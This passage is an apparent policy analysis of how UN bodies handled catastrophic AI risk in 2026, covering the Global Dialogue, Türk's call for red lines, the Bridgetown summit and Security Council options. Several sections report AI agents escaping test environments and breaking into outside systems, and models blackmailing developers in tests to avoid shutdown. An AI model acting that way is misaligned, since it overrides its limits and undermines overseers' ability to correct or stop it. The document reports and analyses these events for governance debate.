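UN officials write their own speeches, and chairs can summarise a meeting without every government approving the wording. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told governments that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. No Assembly resolution on AI has gone that far. He also asked for red lines, meaning AI uses or behaviours that states agree to prohibit outright. Chairs have been more cautious. The two ambassadors who chaired the Global Dialogue in July identified four areas where views were converging, and catastrophic risk was not one of them. In November a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados ended with an appeal that mainly asked for investment.

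### The safety session in Geneva

More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in such discussions, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*. GDN Online noted that the Dialogue was meant to discuss how to set rules, not to write a treaty. In his opening speech, published by the United Nations, Guterres put safety first among four priorities and called on countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility.

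One of the four thematic sessions dealt with safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It lasted almost three hours and paired safety with "interoperability", meaning that countries with different AI laws can still use one another's tests, definitions and incident reports. Much of the session was about how to achieve this interoperability, which a facilitator compared to the adapters that let travellers charge their phones abroad.

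Several speakers raised severe harm or human control, though they had very different things in mind. The source is the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record.

| Speaker | On severe harm or control | Example or request |
|---|---|---|
| France | Some models are "deemed too dangerous to put in anyone's hands" | Independent evaluation of models before release |
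| Brazil | "Humans must retain final control" over decisions that AI supports or affects | Credit, jobs, health care, public services |
| Universal Postal Union | No scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions | A decision to hold or clear a parcel |
| Lu, a member of the Scientific Panel | No deployment if the risk exceeds a government's threshold | Evaluation that includes independent third parties |
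| Rebecca Finlay, co-chair of the session | "Precautionary action" on the most severe risks | The same for vulnerable groups, such as children |
| Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group | "The instinct is to reach for catastrophic risk" | Deepfakes and the doubt they spread |

The French remark is the closest of these to a warning about frontier AI. The delegate did not describe what a dangerous model might do, and went on to discuss election disinformation and young people's mental health.

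Brazil's delegate used "control" to mean that a person should have the last word when a bank or hospital uses AI to make decisions about someone's life. The delegate was not referring to the power to correct or stop an AI system. A government could meet Brazil's demand and still have no plan for an agent that evades shutdown. Because "human control" can refer to either idea, states that endorse the phrase may not agree on the danger.

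The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that links 192 countries' mail services, took a sentence about AI agents from the Panel's Preliminary Report and applied it to customs checks. The agency's representative explained that one automated decision immediately affects everyone further down the chain, and an accident much larger than a misdirected parcel could spread through connected systems in the same way.

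Lu, who works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, came closest to proposing an operative provision. Under Lu's proposal, the government would set a threshold, independent evaluators would help check the system, and a system above the threshold would stay off the market. Panel members may prescribe policy when they speak for themselves.

Gregory argued that the most widespread harm has already arrived, because people can no longer tell which images and recordings are real. He urged the co-chairs to interpret the safety track broadly in their summary. He is right that this harm is more widespread, since deepfakes already reach people in many countries and no AI catastrophe has happened. But that doesn't settle how severe a catastrophe would be, so his argument supports adding deepfakes to the agenda more than removing catastrophic risk. The two subjects still compete for time in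 a three-hour session.

Some governments were more concerned about who defines safety. Pakistan's delegate objected that a few states and firms set the benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and wanted safety norms to come from the UN, where all nations take part as equals. Seema Malhotra, a minister from Britain, which hosted the 2023 Bletchley summit, mentioned frontier AI risks as a subject for joint research among national institutes. She also described British support for AI tools in more than 40 African languages.

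Some of the ideas raised about interoperability would help against a catastrophe, though the speakers did not present them that way. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates pointed out that no country has a legal duty to report AI incidents to others. A safety failure in one country may therefore recur in another before regulators there have heard of the first.

### What the co-chairs kept

The Dialogue's co-chairs were two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, according to Brookings (2026). The abstract of their summary, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists "four areas of emerging convergence":

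1. AI holds promise for development and has wide-ranging implications. Countries should weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not just gain access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and connectivity shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
3. Governments must consider human rights, and in particular the protection of children, throughout the life cycle of AI.
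4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

This is general wording on the five-step test. The co-chairs mention risks once, without saying what they are, and harms once, in connection with children.

These four areas match the four thematic sessions fairly closely, so the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI probably corresponds to the fourth area, where the co-chairs kept interoperability and cooperation. The abstract does not use the words "safe", "secure", "trustworthy", "control" or "oversight". The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinated preparations for the Dialogue, gave safety its own paragraph in *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. That paragraph covers weak evidence, oversight and transparency, but not catastrophe. ITU mentions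 red lines only under human rights.

An abstract this short shows what the co-chairs put first, not everything that delegates said. Still, it is surprising that a text no government could veto is milder about danger than the Compact, which needed every government's acceptance. The format probably explains much of this. Chairs who report convergence can list only what most delegations seemed to share, and two-thirds of the countries present were new to the subject. Chairs also need governments' goodwill for the next session, in May 2027, when governments are supposed to look for "common understandings".

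The statements heard in the room were also an imperfect sample. Microphones switched off when a speaker's time ran out, and the sound cut out just as the Universal Postal Union's representative began to describe the agency's work. Botswana and Togo did not come forward when the chairs called them. A speaker for an Indian research centre said he was replacing a colleague who had not obtained a visa in time.

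### Türk and Guterres in September

The tone changed two months later, on 7 September, when Türk opened a session of the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 states, with a half-hour speech that also covered wars, executions and poverty. In the short passage on AI, transcribed in UN Geneva's *HRC63* (2026), he said he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called an AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. CNA's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* interpreted the first example as a reference to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Blackmail has appeared in several companies' published tests of their models, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

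Türk then asked the countries that host AI developers, and those in the supply chain, to come together around "agreed red lines", with independent verification. His request has more of the parts of an operative provision than most UN texts on civilian AI. It specifies who should act, includes independent verification and, in the two examples, has something like a trigger, but the only duty is to agree. Türk did not say what should happen to a model that crosses a red line, such as whether the developer should delete it, retrain it or only keep it off the market.

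Türk's examples are also much less serious than the risk he named. The Hugging Face agents did little known damage, and nobody was harmed when a model blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test. The examples are evidence that AI systems sometimes resist control, which is one condition for a disaster, but Türk relied on the judgement of people in the industry to conclude from this that there is a risk to all of humanity.

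Even so, Türk asked for limits on what AI systems are capable of, and rules of that kind hardly exist. The European Union has banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but The Next Web pointed out that none of those bans concerns a system's capabilities. A year before Türk spoke, more than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, had called on governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, but no such agreement existed when he spoke.

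The industry's own warnings became much stronger within days. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A colleague still at the company put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed that companies coordinate a slowdown, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the proposal.

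Türk followed up on 14 September with a letter to governments and AI developers, quoted in Arab News' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, in which he wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". This is a looser use of "existential", because a risk to every aspect of life need not be a risk of extinction. He asked states and companies to govern frontier models through multilateral forums, on the basis of human rights law. That basis matters because his office deals with human rights and has no general mandate over technology.

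Two days later Guterres named "three existential threats" at a press conference: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities (Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026)). Inequality is not an extinction threat on any usual reading, so he seems to have used "existential" to describe the gravest problems. Citing the phrase as a finding that AI might end humanity reads too much into it.

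He was clearer about how things might go wrong. He said countries at the frontier of AI should exchange information and agree on common guardrails to avoid a "race to the bottom", which could one day lead to "a gigantic disaster at global level". That describes a catastrophic risk caused by competition. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reported the remark, and also reported that President Donald Trump had called threats that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" that week.

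On 22 September Guterres compared AI with nuclear weapons before the General Assembly, recalling that Cold War rivals had built mechanisms to prevent catastrophe. He proposed "responsible pacing" of AI development and a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*. He said international consensus should be clear that children must not be test subjects for unregulated systems and that machines must not make life-and-death decisions, but he did not include loss of control of a civilian model as a third such point.

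### The Bridgetown summit

A reporter had asked Guterres on 16 September whether the leaders' meeting the following week would be a good moment for a summit on AI. He replied that there was no time to prepare one, but that a serious summit made sense "at the right moment" and having everybody on board was essential. On 23 November he and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. It was much smaller than the Geneva meeting. According to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Gill said in advance that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome and that military AI was not on the agenda.

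The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), they urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal with no firm funding. Guterres wants a global capacity-building fund to start with pledges of about 3 billion dollars, but the hosts named no donors in the declaration.

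The summit made no direct commitment on human control. Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She was probably referring to the declaration that Finland and Norway launched in September. In November, Gill counted 32 states and the European Commission as signatories. China and the United States were not among the original signatories.

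It is even less certain who endorsed the Bridgetown text. Berliner Zeitung reported that it was an open question who would officially join the appeal, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It is safest to describe it as the hosts' text, because attendance, even by a senior American diplomat, does not amount to endorsement.

Most requests at the AI safety summit were for money to build capacity, which is related to safety. Gill cited figures that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A government with no such team might not notice an AI-driven attack on its power grid, let alone stop it. The Scientific Panel issued a brief for the summit on testing models in local languages, and one of its members, Vukosi Marivate, said that models perform worse and may be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.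 Still, this kind of capacity mainly limits damage, since a response team in Bridgetown could not prevent a developer in California from losing control of a model.

Mottley's own demands went further than the Call. She said that if an AI company's agent hacked a bank in Barbados, the company should be liable. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off any model it bought, as a condition of purchase. A small state could write such a clause into its contracts without waiting for the UN, although a large supplier might refuse to sell on those terms. The clause would cover only models the government had bought, not an agent that attacked a bank from elsewhere.

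Guterres also asked for more when speaking for himself than when speaking for the hosts. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as saying that "we" were calling on member states "to begin discussions" on the risk management framework, which a government could do by holding a single meeting. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, citing AFP, quotes him appealing in the first person for the framework to be developed within the next year.

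He was more careful than Türk about existential risk. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* reported that he attributed warnings about it to leading AI developers and said the world had a responsibility to take them seriously. He also said humanity must keep control of its own world. Much of what he said in Bridgetown concerned power passing from states to a few companies, so he may have meant control by public institutions as much as control over machines.

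### What an appeal can achieve

Officials can react faster than the Assembly. Türk sent his letter two days after Amodei's proposal, while governments took seven months to get from the first consultation to the adoption of resolution 79/325. Officials can also use a word such as "existential" without persuading 193 governments. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017. Türk and Guterres may have contributed to the increase, but the industry's own warnings and the Hugging Face incident are more likely causes.

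States seem more willing to accept proposals from Guterres and his advisers when the proposals demand little. They created the panel and the dialogue that his advisers had proposed, but they will miss his 2026 deadline for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, which would restrict their armies. A discussion of catastrophic AI risk would also demand little of states, while Türk's red lines would restrict them.

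Neither man can compel a government or a company to act, and the Human Rights Council, which Türk addressed, cannot bind states either. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that in the United States, where many of the leading developers are, Trump hosted technology executives in September who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on safety. Their companies were likely to give more weight to a code sponsored by their own president than to a letter from Geneva.

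Texts that nobody negotiates also get less scrutiny. In *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, attributed Bengio's July remark about catastrophic harm to the Panel as a whole. Bengio had said there was no guarantee against such harm, but UNRIC turned this into a warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". Delegates negotiating a resolution line by line would probably have caught both changes.

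An official's position also lasts only as long as their time in office. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reported that Türk won a new four-year term in July despite opposition from Moscow and Washington. He can therefore keep pressing for red lines. Guterres leaves at the end of December 2026, five months before the next Dialogue. He said in Bridgetown that he will advise his successor to make control of AI a priority, but governments had not yet chosen a successor at that point.

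## Can the Security Council act on catastrophic AI risk?

Unlike Türk or Guterres, the Security Council can place a legal duty on every government. It could use that power to address catastrophic AI risk, much as it did in 2004 for weapons of mass destruction. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a measure, and in September 2026 the United States told the Council that it rejects any global scheme to control AI. The Council has discussed AI repeatedly since 2023 without reaching a decision.

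### How the Council creates a duty

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council first determines that there is a "threat to the peace", a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in practice the Council decides by vote what counts as one. In 2014 it found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was such a threat, though no military action had caused it. The Council could make the same finding about AI without a war, and before any disaster had happened.

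The finding allows the Council to use Chapter VII of the Charter. Article 41 covers measures without force, such as trade sanctions, and Article 42 covers military action. The finding does not create duties by itself. In the Ebola resolution, for example, the Council mainly urged governments to help.

A binding resolution needs the support of nine of the Council's fifteen members and no vote against from a permanent member. An abstention does not block it. Procedural questions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda, cannot be vetoed, which helps explain why the Council discusses many more subjects than it acts on. In December 2021, for example, twelve members supported a draft asking the Secretary-General to make climate risks part of the UN's work on preventing conflict, but Russia vetoed it.

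Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Any UN member may bring a matter to the Security Council, so Australia could have brought this one, and nine Council members could have put it on the agenda even if the United States objected. But few of them would have called a leak of health statistics a threat to the peace. Many more would have if the agent had shut down hospitals in ten countries. Even then, the United States could have vetoed an order to restrain an American company.

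### Resolution 1540 as a model

The nearest precedent for a rule on AI is resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in April 2004. Earlier that year, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mostly place duties on states, so a private trafficker could exploit any country with weak laws.

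The Council declared the spread of these weapons a threat to peace and security and decided that all states "shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" to keep them from non-state actors. It also required controls on related materials and set up a committee of its own members to follow progress. On the five-step test, this is an operative provision with a weak check. The actor is every state, and the duty to legislate applied at once, with no further trigger. The committee reads government reports but cannot inspect a laboratory or punish anyone.

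An AI version could copy much of this structure:

| What states must do under resolution 1540 | Possible AI counterpart | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban non-state actors from making or acquiring the weapons | Ban the use of AI to make them | The 2004 ban already applies, whatever tools people use |
| Account for and secure dangerous materials | Secure the weights of dangerous models (the files that contain a trained model) | A thief can copy a file without removing it, and companies have already published many weights |
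| Control borders and exports | Control exports of models | People can use a model over the internet without moving it across a border |
| Report to the Council's committee | Report on model tests and serious incidents | Companies hold most of the information |

The first row matters most for misuse. Someone who uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon is already breaking a law that resolution 1540 requires every state to have. But the resolution places no duty on a developer whose model helped unintentionally. The Council could fill that gap by requiring each state to make developers test, before release, whether their models can help people make such weapons. It could also rely partly on existing wording, because the resolution's "related materials" include technology on national control lists. A government that put a dangerous model's weights on its list could argue that the resolution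 requires it to control them.

Loss of control would fit less well. The Council has the legal power to make states regulate models that evade shutdown, and a private developer would normally count as a non-state actor. But no treaty defines a dangerously uncontrollable model, and the same model may be useful to millions of people. In 2004, by contrast, the Council could build on treaties that already defined and condemned the weapons, and no legitimate business wanted a nuclear bomb. Accidents raise a similar problem, since an AI agent that misjudges the load on a power grid is not being used as a weapon.

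Resolution 1540 is about non-state actors, so a rule modelled closely on it would also leave out governments' own projects, such as a dangerous system that an army built for itself.

The politics would be harder too. In 2004 the permanent members mostly asked other countries to tighten their laws and took on little burden themselves. The main burden of an AI resolution would fall on companies in the United States and China, and both countries have a veto. Even in 2004, India and Pakistan objected that fifteen states were legislating for everyone, although Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour.

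That objection has come up again over AI. At the Council's September 2026 meeting, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had too little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has also pointed out that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

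### The meetings from 2023 to 2025

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Council members also held informal meetings, including one on disinformation. None of the three formal meetings up to September 2025 ended with a decision. At a briefing, invited speakers and then governments make statements, and the Council adopts a text only if its members have negotiated one separately.

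At the 2023 meeting, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the world could not rely on a handful of companies to guarantee the safety of systems prone to "chaotic or unpredictable behavior". He wanted governments to develop ways to test for dangerous capabilities and flaws (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people (ThePrint, *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*).

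The December 2024 meeting dealt more with war. Guterres asked for "international guard-rails" and said states must avoid at all costs integrating AI with nuclear weapons. Russia warned against Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting. Less than two years later, the United States told the Council to keep out of global governance.

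In September 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate, at which states outside the Council could also speak. Bengio told the members that AI might come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control, putting humanity as a whole at risk", and that governments should plan for this even if the probability was small. He also called for research into verification technology, because countries that distrust one another will want to check compliance. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), records both remarks. The other expert, the computer scientist Yejin Choi, was more concerned that a few companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and called for smaller systems that more people could afford.

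Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said the Council must "rise to govern the age of AI", as it had once met the challenge of nuclear weapons. Sierra Leone's foreign minister suggested more modest steps, such as encouraging good practice in peace operations and promoting safeguards for human control in military uses. Both remarks are in WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said that an AI race without matching work on safety could carry an existential risk for humanity, much like an arms race. But he called discussion in the Council premature, partly because Western countries were over-represented there, according to TASS's *Гонка ИИ может нести экзистенциальный риск для человечества*. He preferred bodies open to all states, such as the expert group on autonomous weapons. Russia has resisted binding rules on those weapons, which makes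 the suggestion less reassuring.

### Four briefers on 23 September 2026

France held the Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and convened a meeting on AI and international security during the General Assembly's high-level week. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

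The summer's incidents made the subject urgent. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face, in reconstructing the July break-in, counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached external systems during tests.

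Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour and that the dangers were "real and imminent". The companies say they would slow down if competition allowed it, but Bengio said that they can.

Bengio proposed a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Stanciuc adds that he called for licences for frontier AI. Developers would presumably need a government's permission before building or releasing such a model. The Panel that Bengio co-chairs is not allowed to prescribe policy, so the call for licences was his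 own.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." He also feared that one person, company or country might use the strongest models to impose its vision on everyone else. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. Xinhua's account does not say who would judge that evidence. OpenAI's own agents had escaped their test environment two months earlier.

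He proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, a rapid system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about new threats. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that he also said OpenAI had once slowed its development on its own because of safety concerns.

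Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued most directly that the subject belonged before the Council. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he said that misuse and loss of control were too serious to leave to ministries of economy or communications. He expected what he calls a "country of geniuses" in data centres within a year or two, perhaps sooner, and said badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity. He said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but that no company could manage the risks alone.

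Amodei proposed cooperation in three areas. The first was narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was evaluation and verification, so that states could assess frontier models and check that others were keeping their promises. The third was common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security.

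Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the target in July, was wary of the other briefers' tone. He said that describing AI in human terms and with science-fiction images spreads fear, and that fear should not drive decisions. He saw the greatest risk as an "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers have better systems than defenders, or a handful of companies and countries have better ones than everyone else. He suggested that companies might have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI. The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

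The four agreed most clearly on incident reporting. All wanted information about serious incidents shared beyond the company involved, though they differed on who should get it and how much. The proposal also requires the least agreement about the future, since a government that doubts AI will ever escape human control still has reason to want to know about a break-in.

They were further apart on openness. A duty to secure model weights, as in an AI version of resolution 1540, would conflict with Delangue's request for more open-source AI, at least for the most dangerous models. All three also have commercial interests. Delangue runs a platform for sharing models, while Altman and Amodei sell access to models they keep closed and would gain if common standards also bound their competitors. These interests are a reason to check their proposals, but not to dismiss the incidents, which several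 organisations have documented.

### What the permanent members answered

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University, France had prepared an argument that the Council should deal with frontier AI because AI gives more people access to expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses in cyberspace, biology and chemistry. This reasoning resembles that of resolution 1540, and it makes a stronger case for addressing misuse than loss of control. An unnamed European diplomat gave another reason in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, asking whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war.

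According to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*, Barrot compared the moment to the early atomic age and said that countries must now regulate AI together to benefit from it and "avoid the worst". The reports do not mention a French draft resolution.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with AI companies that governments could not leave it to the companies to prevent disaster. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he called for rigorous testing of frontier models, government access to see what the companies are doing, and stronger defences for when models are misused anyway. Britain wants to work towards a single set of global principles and standards, but Miliband pointed to its G20 presidency in 2027 as the place to pursue AI policy. In the published part of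 his speech, he did not ask the Council for a binding rule.

The United States had given its answer the day before, on 22 September, when Trump told the General Assembly that he would not accept a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He said his government would promote the technology instead of restraining it, but would watch it closely through the Department of Justice. He also compared warnings that AI will kill everyone to warnings about climate change, which he considers exaggerated.

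Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the position in the Council. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the US mission, as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. According to dpa-AFX, he said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices that help countries build their own expertise.

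When Kratsios spoke of "superintelligence", he was using the administration's new official name for AI in general, a term Trump had announced the day before, as RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* explains. Without that context, the word could sound like an admission that AI far beyond human ability already exists.

His best argument was "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Rules written too early may target the wrong things. But Bengio says even the developers do not know how to make their systems reliably safe, so a government that waited for full understanding might wait until after a disaster. Britain's request for access to what companies are doing would help governments understand the technology, and they could agree to it without creating a global regulator.

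The United States rejected global structures, but not all cooperation. It was discussing a notification system for AI incidents with China at the time. A year earlier, Trump had told the Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of AI. Amodei's narrow ban may therefore be the proposal least likely to draw an American veto, though Kratsios did not endorse it in the reported remarks.

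China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position on governance. According to CNews, he called for a consensus-based global system as soon as possible, with institutions to safeguard peace and security, technical standards and emergency response. He accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their lead through monopoly, and said rival technology blocs would fragment standards and put global security "in serious jeopardy". He also wanted technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight.

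Fu may be less favourable to a Council resolution than he sounds. A system based on consensus lets any participant, including China, block it. In the reported remarks, he warned of monopoly and incompatible systems, not mass death or loss of control. He also promoted open-source AI, which would be hard to combine with strict controls on model weights. China's president, Xi Jinping, came closer to the subject in Washington the next day, when he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

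The accounts by Xinhua, dpa-AFX and Hürriyet Daily News do not report what Russia said on 23 September. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, explained its position in a Council debate on technology and maritime security reported in October. According to the Russian site Mosregtoday, citing TASS, he said that technical progress threatens international peace and security only in the wrong hands. He also saw no convincing reason for additional limits on military AI.

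Russia could accept his principle and still support a resolution against terrorists who use AI, because resolution 1540 is also about weapons in the wrong hands. But the principle would give Russia grounds to oppose a finding under Article 39 that frontier AI is itself a threat to peace. It also does not clearly cover loss of control, because an AI agent that escapes its developers is in nobody's hands.

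Some elected members wanted faster action. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, said, "We must not allow the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe." The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development, RMF24 reported.

### The November debate

Latvia, as Council president, convened an open debate on 24 November about resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) listed early warning, mediation and peacekeeping among the debate's subjects, so frontier AI was only part of the discussion. Representatives of 85 states and six international organisations and mechanisms took part, according to Huế Ngày Nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026).

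Guterres repeated his September proposal for a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He also asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He called integrating AI with nuclear command a "recipe for catastrophe", a danger the Assembly had already identified in resolution 80/23. Much of the rest of his speech was about targeting, disinformation and competition for minerals and energy.

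In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), the UN Secretary-General presents the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel as the means of building cooperation. He said the Security Council has a "special duty" to ensure that competition over new technologies does not destabilise peace, but he did not ask it to write the baselines. This leaves the Council, the UN body with the strongest powers, in a supporting role on frontier AI.

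Several states raised concerns about terrorists. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reported that India's ambassador called misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors "a matter of grave concern". Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN* reported that the Saudi representative also warned that terrorist groups could use new technologies to build up their military capabilities. Neither asked for a new version of resolution 1540 in the reported remarks, but terrorist misuse is the concern for which that resolution offers the clearest model.

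According to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*, Nebenzya said that the foundations of international security, including the Charter and international law, remained as relevant as ever. That view doesn't rule out new rules, but it isn't a reason to write any.

By early December, no Council member was publicly known to be drafting a resolution on frontier AI, though a draft may exist, since diplomats often circulate them privately. American opposition would also block a presidential statement, a milder text that the Council's president reads out on behalf of its members, because all fifteen must agree to it. The same rule applies to press statements.

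On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree on the principle that humans always keep control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain can submit a draft resolution to the Council at any time.

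## Should catastrophic risk take a place beside development and present harms?

There is a good argument for discussing catastrophic AI risk alongside development and the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. That argument does not justify putting catastrophic risk first, and few governments do. About two-thirds of the speakers in the General Assembly's 2026 debate raised AI, but many of those from developing countries wanted access to the technology and a say in its rules.

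### The argument for including it

The argument has four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would do enormous harm, some of it irreversible.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. Science cannot rule such a catastrophe out.
4. Countries without frontier developers have no other say over the risk.

If all four hold, governments have a reason to put the risk on a common agenda, because most of the countries that would suffer could not protect themselves alone.

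The first premise is nearly true by definition, but irreversibility strengthens it. Governments usually learn from accidents, as when plane crashes led to better aviation rules, but they could learn little from an AI system that nobody could switch off. The second premise fits misuse and loss of control better than accidents. A virus would cross borders, and so would an agent that copied itself to servers abroad, but the failure of one country's power grid might not.

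The third premise is too weak as it stands, because science cannot rule out a great many things. The usual defence is that the bigger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "AI doomsday", sums this up. Taken alone, that principle would justify attention to any disaster that someone can imagine. The premise also needs some evidence of how the disaster could come about. There is some for loss of control, since OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026, and the Scientific Panel found that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI.

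The fourth premise is most relevant to small states. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). But "no other say" is an exaggeration. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, describes an expert meeting in Geneva where participants stressed the leverage of countries on the "demand side", which can set conditions on access to their markets, energy, public contracts and components. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has cobalt, for example, and Mottley wants a cut-off clause in her government's AI contracts. A single small country that used this leverage would probably just lose a supplier, so "little other say" is about right.

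With those two corrections, the argument gives governments a reason to discuss the risk, but it does not show how much time they should spend on it compared with other issues.

### An example with invented numbers

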